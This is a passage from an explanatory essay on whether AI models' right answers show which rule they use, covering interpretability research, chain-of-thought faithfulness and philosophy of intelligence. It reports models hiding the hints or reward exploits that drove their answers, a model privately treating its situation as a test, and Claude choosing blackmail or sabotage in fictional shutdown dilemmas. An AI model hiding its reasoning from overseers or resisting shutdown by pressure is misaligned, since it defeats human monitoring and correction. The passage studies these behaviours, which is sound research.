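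| No loops | none | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| No loops | correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| No loops | swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped steps did at least as well as those trained on correct ones in all four comparisons shown. Their written steps described some other maze, so the models can't have worked out the path from them. Yet models that wrote no steps did far worse. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the steps need to be consistent in form rather than correct. Perhaps any long text helps by giving the network more computation before it answers, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

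The evidence is less clear for the models trained on correct steps. On mazes without loops, nearly all correct paths came with valid steps, so the two were more closely connected than the researchers' conclusions suggest. The connection was weaker in a separate experiment on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. The model found only 16.2% of the paths, and just over half of those came with valid steps.

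Further training that rewards only correct paths can make the reasoning steps worse, but doesn't always. For the model trained on random walls, this training raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, accuracy also rose, and the steps stayed about 98% valid.

These networks had about 380 million weights and were trained only on mazes, although the researchers report largely consistent results for Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model. The experiment shows that sensible-looking steps can accompany right answers without producing them, but not that this usually happens in large models, whose developers don't deliberately train them on irrelevant steps. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues more generally against treating intermediate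 steps as a record of thought.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test existing models by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint pointing to one of the options, such as a remark that a professor prefers it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether models' reasoning mentions the hints that changed their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned these hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A grader checking each step might have found nothing wrong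 with such reasoning, because a model can write a sound argument for an answer it chose for another reason.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. They also depend on how researchers classify the responses. In other work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

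By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress what they recognise, although an answer much shorter than the reasoning would leave out a lot anyway. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary models do. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings, so the problem is not limited to planted hints.

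A model needs to write down almost nothing to use the hint "the answer is A", so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics questions that the models had failed in all ten attempts, each with a clue to the answer. One clue was an email about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. Adding 4 to the pasta's original length of 11 inches gives the answer, 15.

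METR first measured how well each model could solve a clue without writing any reasoning. It then examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. Only three plausibly omitted both the reasoning steps and any statement that the model was using a clue. This standard is looser than Chen and colleagues', since a model can pass by working through the clue without mentioning where it came from. By the stricter standard, the models' reasoning was not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

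The reasoning was still informative. Another model, o3, read it without seeing the clue and judged whether the solver had used one. It was correct in 99.3% of the cases in which the solver had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it had not. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and this may have made their reasoning more explicit about using them.

So written steps are better evidence when the model needs them to do the task. But a model may need to write steps without needing them to be correct. The maze models did poorly without steps and well with irrelevant ones. METR also accepts that the reasoning is not guaranteed to be intelligible. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on particular steps by changing them. Young describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it.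 How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably by task.

### What do wrong steps show?

Even if correct steps don't prove that a model used a rule, wrong steps could still prove that it lacks the rule. Whether they do was the issue in a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules, and used a simulator to check every move. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

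Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle passed a certain size, around eight or nine disks for some models. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had measured something else. Models sometimes stopped because the list of moves was getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program instead, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle, though he ran only a few trials. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs can't do it in a boat that holds three.

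Lawsen later said that his paper was a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder, but other researchers confirmed the point about River Crossing. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four people. Unsolvable puzzles don't explain every failure in the Apple study, though, because one model went wrong at the fourth move of a solvable puzzle with three pairs.

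Output length can't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results. Lawsen's own estimate is ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, which leaves room for 12 disks within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still struggled with about eight disks or more. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks with no output cut off, and also concluded that length was not the main obstacle.

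Occasional slips explain more, because a model that knows the procedure but gets 1% of its moves wrong will solve a five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, an eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and a ten-disk puzzle almost never. But a constant error rate doesn't quite fit either. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2%. At that rate, a model would solve five-disk puzzles only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Its moves apparently became less reliable as the puzzle grew, perhaps because it had more disks to keep track of.

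The failures are therefore good evidence that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure, even when they were given it, but weak evidence that they lacked the rule. The short programs don't prove that the models had the rule, since the Tower of Hanoi is a classic puzzle and a model could recall its solution without being able to follow it.

A more informative test separates the possible causes of a wrong move. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy and makes the model write the position of the disks after every move, so a researcher can see whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a case in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, lost track. With seven disks, it made 22 correct moves, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued, and at move 63 it wrote that all the disks had reached the last peg, although the puzzle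 needs 127 moves.

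## Can looking inside the model show which rule it uses?

A model's answers, rule statements and written reasoning are all text that it outputs. Anyone with the model's weights can also inspect the computation that produces this text, because every step from prompt to answer is arithmetic. A researcher can record the numbers in that computation, or change some of them and let the rest run. But the weights come from training rather than from a programmer, so researchers have to work out what the arithmetic does. They have come closest to a full answer on a task with only 12,769 possible inputs.

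### Adding by turning

In modular addition, the count starts again after a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition with the numbers 0 to 112, where 70 + 60 is 17. They used 30% of the possible pairs for training and tested the networks on the rest.

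The network they studied most closely adds by rotation. On a 12-hour clock each hour is worth 30°, so 10 is 300° and 3 is 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y
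```

For 300° and 90°, the first line gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the second gives (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Those are the cosine and sine of 30°.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the clock. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. If the clock's 113 numbers are in order, consecutive numbers are only 3.2° apart, and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using five clocks, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer one higher would score about −2.

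Finding circles in a network's weights would only suggest that the account is right, so Nanda and colleagues also tested it by interfering with the network. They replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons (the small units that make up one of its layers) with formulas built from sines and cosines, and its accuracy did not change. Its predictions became much worse when they removed any one of the five clocks from the output, but improved when they removed everything else, which cut the loss by 70%.

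### Changes that the test score missed

These networks get every training pair right early on, do badly on new pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), and then rather suddenly get almost all of the new pairs right. This pattern is known as grokking. From the test score alone, it looks as if the network memorised for a long time and then discovered the rule.

After Nanda and colleagues found which five clocks the finished network used, they measured how much earlier versions depended on them. Restricted loss is the network's error when only these clocks contribute to its output. It falls as rotation starts to work. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when only these clocks are removed. It rises as the network stops relying on memory for those pairs.

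| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

In the middle period, the network was switching from memory to rotation on pairs it already answered perfectly, so two different methods produced the same perfect training score at different times. The test score was also misleading, but in the opposite direction from the cases of McCoy and colleagues. The network did badly on new pairs even though it already contained much of the right method, because memorised material interfered. This is competence without performance in Firestone's sense, and measuring the restricted loss follows his advice to remove the suspected obstacle.

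The researchers could define the two measures only after analyzing the inner workings of the trained network, which limits the measures' use elsewhere. They also could not predict when the jump would come.

### Two networks with perfect scores

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 numbers, and found that some use a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues found. They call the earlier method the Clock and the other the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs.

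A 12-hour clock shows why that works. The midpoint between 12 and 1 lies in the direction the hour hand points at 12:30, and the midpoint between 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction. Both pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and so do 10 and 3, whose midpoint is on the same line through the centre but closer in. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one such line, and each sum has its own line. The network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, which amounts to dividing the disc into slices.

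The method cannot distinguish between sums when the two numbers in each pair are opposite each other on the clock, because the halfway point is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not on another. When Zhong and colleagues left their Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and with six it got them all right.

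So here are two networks that give the same answer to every possible question and compute it differently, which is the second gap in the plainest form anyone has found. The scores behind the answers do differ:

```
Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))
```

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks when a and b are far apart on the circle, so the network is less confident about those sums. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs, and got 0.17 for their typical Pizza network and 0.85 for their typical Clock. A researcher who can see a model's probabilities as well as its answers may therefore be able to distinguish methods with the same accuracy, but someone must first work out how each method would affect those probabilities.

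The comparison also shows that a formula can partly fit a network's scores even when it describes a method the network does not use. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. Without the Pizza result for comparison, 75% might have looked like decent support for the Clock formula.

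A network's design influenced which method it learned. Networks that relied more on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, tended to learn the Clock, though wider networks needed more attention to do so. Many networks learned neither method cleanly. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers.

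Whether these count as different rules depends on how finely one describes them. Described coarsely, the Clock and the Pizza both put the numbers on circles and combine them, much as B + C and A + B + C − A both add the last two numbers. A finer description separates them, because they fail differently when damaged, as the experiment with one circle showed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm lies behind the various circuits. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric addition well outside the original setting, in a network that generates images of its answers.

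### Reading a value and changing it

Language models are too large for anyone to check every weight, so researchers usually start with a narrower question, such as whether a model represents some quantity at all. One tool for this is a probe. In the list example, a researcher could look for B + C as follows:

1. Run the model on many lists and record the numbers it computes at one layer.
2. Label each record with the true value of B + C.
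3. Train a small separate program, the probe, to predict the label from the record.
4. Test the probe on lists it has not seen.

A successful probe shows that B + C can be recovered from that layer, but not that the model uses it. If every list ends in 7, a probe for B + C will also succeed on a model that adds 7 to the middle number, because the two totals are always equal. A flexible probe can also compute the sum itself, since any model has to keep B and C somewhere. Researchers guard against this by using very simple probes and by trying the same probe on an untrained network. The problem arose with the taxi models of Vafa and colleagues, where a simple probe usually found the right intersection although the models had no coherent street map.

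Researchers can test whether a model uses a value by changing it. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on [1,2,3], where B + C is 5, and saves the numbers from the place in the model that might hold this sum. The researcher then runs the model on [3,4,7], whose correct answer is [11,11,7], and partway through replaces the numbers at that place with the saved ones. If that place supplies only the sum, the answer should become [5,5,7], with the last entry still copied from the second list. If the answer stays [11,11,7], the model probably wasn't using the value held there.

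Patching can also mislead. A model may hold the same value in two places, so that replacing one copy has no effect. The swapped numbers may also carry more than the sum. If the answer were [5,5,3], the researcher would have moved the last number along with the sum. A swap can also put the network into a state that no real prompt produces, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

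### How language models add

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used both tools to study how four language models, the largest being Llama 3 70B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced parts of the model's computation on this prompt with the same parts from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far each swap moved the model's probability from 158 towards 38. Swapping most of the attention components had little effect. In Llama 3 8B, a simple probe could recover the answer only at the last position in the prompt and only from layer 16 onwards, which suggested that the neurons in the later layers produce the answer.

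In each of those layers, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) were enough for correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each one was active. One neuron responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every answer in that range. Others responded to a certain range or pattern in the numbers being added. No single neuron raises the probability of 158 alone, but many raise it slightly, and these increases add up. An automatic procedure sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such types. The researchers call this collection of neurons a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a general algorithm nor memorised sums.

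The models therefore fall between the adding part and the lookup table of the list example, since damaging a neuron for results between 150 and 180 would weaken the answers in that range, rather than all of them or just one. The evidence for the individual types of heuristic is weaker than the evidence for the rotating network. The researchers drew up their list of heuristics by looking at neuron activity, then counted a neuron as an example of a heuristic if its activity overlapped by 60% with the pattern expected from that heuristic. They also studied only sums that the models got right, with numbers up to about 1,000 and no written working. A model that adds longer numbers by writing out the columns may use a different method.

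In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a more orderly method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. To add 36 and 59, the model uses parallel paths. One path estimates that the total is in the low nineties. Another uses the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Only one number near the estimate ends in 5, so the model answers 95.

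This method always gives the correct answer if its estimate is always less than 5 away from the true total, because only one candidate then has the right last digit. It would give the same answers as carrying for every sum in that range, although it never carries anything. The last-digit path is also used for more than sums written with a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found the same component at work where a text called for an addition without stating one, for instance when the model predicted the year of a journal from its volume number.

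When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method, in which 6 and 9 make 15, the 1 carries over, and the tens come to 9. That method is correct and predicts every right answer the model gives, but the model didn't use it, so the explanation is unfaithful, like that of the invented model that claimed to divide by 9. Presumably the model learned to add from the need to predict totals, and learned to explain addition separately, from text in which people explain it. The finding concerns one model from 2024 doing short sums without writing out the steps, so it doesn't show whether a current model's account of a longer calculation is any better.

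Looking inside a model can also show that its written reasoning misstates how it reached an answer. Anthropic's summary post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes a calculation in which Claude first settled on the number it should end up with and then found steps that led there. A grader who read only those steps would have seen the usual order, from premises to result.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a substitute for parts of Claude rather than its own neurons. They built the substitute from components that are easier to interpret, then checked their main conclusions by intervening in the real model. They reported that the method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

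### The board inside an Othello model

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the model almost always continued with a legal move. Researchers have since argued extensively about how it works inside.

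The researchers then tried to read the board from the model's internal numbers. Simple probes, which classified each square as black, white or empty, got about a fifth of the squares wrong. More flexible probes got only about 2% wrong, compared with about a quarter when the same probes were used on an untrained network. To check whether the model used this board, the researchers altered its internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The model's next moves changed to those that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that board.

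A flexible probe might still have been working out the board itself from scattered information in the model. In 2023 Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg removed most of that doubt by showing that simple probes work well when trained to detect "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so whose disc it is matters more than its colour. The earlier simple probes were trained to detect colour, and they failed even though the model represented the board. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some piece of knowledge.

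How the model works out the board is less settled. In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported that many of the model's neurons follow rules about only a few squares each, and concluded that it had learned a bag of heuristics. The model would count as having learned Othello if that means keeping track of the board and choosing moves accordingly, but not if it means having one general procedure for flipping discs.

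The two descriptions are compatible, since many local rules can together maintain an accurate board, just as the arithmetic neurons together find a total. But a general procedure should work on any position, while a collection of local rules may fail on patterns that were rare in training. In behavioural tests by Vafa and colleagues, how well an Othello model tracked the board depended heavily on which games it had trained on, which fits this mixed picture.

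### Several explanations for one network

It would be reassuring if enough internal evidence always led to a single account. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks so small that they could search through the possible explanations exhaustively. One of their tasks was "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to compute it:

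```
(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
```

Researchers generally look for an explanation in one of two ways. They can find the part of the network that produces the behaviour and then interpret it, or they can pick a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network that match its steps. Méloux and colleagues tried both, using the usual criteria, and neither gave a unique answer. Different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and several incompatible algorithms could pass the intervention tests. The first gap therefore has a counterpart inside the network, because the available tests fit more than one account of the computation.

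Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result in the same year. To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's internal numbers to the quantities they represent in the algorithm. The researcher tests the mapping by changing a quantity in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether both give the same output. Sutter and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, a mapping that passes this test exists between any network and any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be.

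One demonstration used language models whose weights were still random. The task was to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A random network can't do this. Yet with a complicated enough mapping between the network's internals and an algorithm for the task, the two matched in 100% of the interventions. The match came almost entirely from the mapping rather than the network.

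The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as sums of the model's internal numbers with fixed weights. The modular addition results hold up well by this standard because the mapping is simple and the account makes detailed predictions about hundreds of neurons and the effect of removing a clock. But the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, which the data don't establish. Preferring simple rules when interpreting a high score is the same kind of assumption. The restriction can also be too strict, as it would have been for Othello if nobody had tried labelling the pieces "mine" and "theirs".

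These results are about what counts as proof, and researchers can still compare specific explanations. Zhong and colleagues compared two descriptions of their network that predicted different patterns, and the Pizza fitted much better. They did not have to show that it was the only possible description. Similarly, an auditor who wants to know whether a model adds 7 or adds the last number needs only an intervention for which the two rules predict different results.

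### How far from a complete account?

Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work for one small network with one task. Since then, two of the main research groups have moved away from trying to do the same for whole language models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical aims. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that this full understanding has proved hard to reach, and that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

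The change is partly because text alone is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, grading the written steps covers less of it.

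Translating a model's internal numbers into sentences has proved more practical. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of a language model. One copy learns to describe a set of internal numbers in words, and the other learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the description leaves out too much, the rebuilding fails. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model internally classed its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

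However, the training rewards only the rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in it explicitly makes the descriptions faithful or even readable, so they checked their findings with other methods. A description can also be accurate about what the numbers contain without showing whether the model uses that information, which is a long-standing problem with probes. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

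Some researchers think the field gave up on a full account too early. Many had stopped studying individual neurons because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is that the field misread this evidence and that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons in language models can be described briefly and behave predictably.

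Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar view by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel, two seemingly unrelated subjects, because both answers begin with "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

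Readable neurons would make it easier to find out which rule a model uses, but they would not be enough on their own. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In the arithmetic study, Nikankin and colleagues could describe nine in ten of the important neurons, but they still had to show separately that the answers came from the neurons' combined effect and not from some procedure they had overlooked.

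## When does it matter which rule produced the right answers?

Finding out which rule a model uses takes a lot of work, and sometimes nobody needs to know. For example, someone who only wants correct lists can ignore how the model adds. Some philosophers go much further and hold that a system understands what it is doing if it succeeds reliably in enough situations, whatever goes on inside it.

### Is reliable success enough?

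Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Daniel Dennett later argued that a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. Both standards for understanding are hard to meet. BERT would not meet Dennett's, because anyone who assumed that it understood sentences would have predicted its answers to the HANS pairs poorly.

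Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that no amount of good behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. Block first made Turing's test as strong as he could. The test relies on human judges, who are too easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" produced a stock question about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore dropped the judge and defined intelligence, for the sake of argument, as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This definition covers every possible input, so it doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right question.

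He then described a machine that meets the definition. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one of them always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever joke it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

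Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but people would stop calling him a genius once they found out how he did it. So our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows that good performance can mislead.

Block's machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because he is arguing against a definition. If intelligence simply meant the capacity for sensible replies, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, and it isn't one. The obvious obstacle to building the machine is the number of conversations. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more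 than the number of particles in the universe.

This seems right as a point about definitions, but someone reading a test score wants to know what actually produced the answers, and can ignore machines that cannot exist. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. To store all their sums, a model with a trillion weights would have to fit some 80 million sums in each weight, so if it adds randomly chosen pairs correctly, it isn't looking them up. But a table of the 1,000 lists with entries from 0 to 9 would easily fit in a very small model.

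The size of a task can therefore rule out a lookup table without anyone inspecting the model, but it can't rule out shortcuts. The shortcut "add 7 to the middle number", for example, takes no more space to store than the rule "add the last two numbers". Most of the wrong rules researchers have found in real models are short.

Some of Block's opponents might add the limit on size to their definition, saying that intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies by a method that doesn't need an explosively growing amount of search. Block replies that this defines intelligence partly by what happens inside, which is the view he is defending. He also thinks the new definition is hard to get right. If the method must avoid such growth altogether, people may not qualify, since human thinking may only delay it for long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, some version of his machine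 may qualify too.

Block's argument requires only that some ways of producing the right behaviour, such as looking everything up, don't count as intelligent. It allows an intelligent system to work differently from people. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and whose minds turn out to process information quite differently from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent.

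### Who decides which rule is the right one?

Researchers who mark a model down for missing the intended rule may be showing a similar chauvinism. Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, likewise objects that the ARC puzzles require the solver to work out which rule the author had in mind, although the examples fit more than one. He also doubts that people abstract and reason in the way the puzzle designers assume.

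The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call the general mistake mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a model's method as not genuinely competent because it differs from the human one. Some sound methods are ones no person would think of. The Pizza network adds correctly by finding the point halfway between two numbers on a circle, and Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining a rough total with a last digit. People don't always find the intended rule either, and they gave some other rule for about 7% of their correct ConceptARC grids.

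Beger and colleagues accept much of this. They don't call the unintended rules incorrect, and they think we sometimes want unhumanlike reasoning, for instance when a system looks for new patterns in protein sequences. But François Chollet, who created ARC, offered it as a measure of "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence" and as a fair way to compare machines with people. When a company cites a high ARC score as evidence of humanlike abstraction, it is reasonable to check that claim.

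Chollet also stated the assumptions behind the puzzles, which include objects, numbers, simple geometry and a preference for simple rules built from these. This partly answers Downes, because the assumptions narrow down the rules that the examples leave open. It does not help a solver that lacks them, since the grids alone don't contain them.

The reply works only where somebody has claimed that a model is humanlike. A better general objection to a rule is that it depends on something that shouldn't matter. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong grid for the new case. Like Claude Sonnet 4's rule for the middle colour, it depends on arbitrary colour numbers, which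 would be an equally good reason to reject it if a person had proposed it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding also differs from the one people learn at school, but it doesn't depend on anything irrelevant to the sum.

So whoever sets a task has to decide which changes to the input a model should still answer correctly after. That is still a human decision, but it concerns the task rather than how much a model resembles us. Familiar concepts also have a practical advantage. Beger and colleagues argue that models need to grasp the abstractions people use to explain themselves to the people they work with. Someone who knows that a model removes the top and bottom objects can predict its output on the next grid much more easily than someone who has to sort shapes by size and colour number.

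### The same skill with a different goal

Two rules that have always given the same results can start to give different ones when conditions change. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with small networks that learned to play a video game called CoinRun, in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward.

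The researchers then moved the coin. The networks still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation. A system's abilities carry over to new conditions, but it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

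No score on the original levels could have revealed the problem, however many levels the researchers used. The orbit model gave erratic answers when its task changed from positions to forces, but these networks could still get past obstacles and used that skill to reach the wrong place. This kind of failure is the main reason people who work on AI safety worry about which rule a capable system has learned.

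### Good behaviour that stays near the test

Anthropic ran into a similar problem with large language models. It tests its Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which they could reach a goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. For each, it reports how often the model did the wrong thing, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

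| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model declines and discusses its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The small effect in the second row is surprising, because all of the roughly 10,000 examples showed the model declining a temptation much like those in the tests. One explanation may be that such examples fit many rules. A model that ignores a chance to sabotage a rival may be following "don't sabotage" or "finish the assigned task first". To get the better examples in the next two rows, the researchers told the model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human authority while it wrote its answers, then removed that instruction before training.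 The answers ended in the same decision but were more likely to give ethical reasons for it, which would exclude some of the other rules. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to know exactly why the training worked, so this explanation is only plausible.

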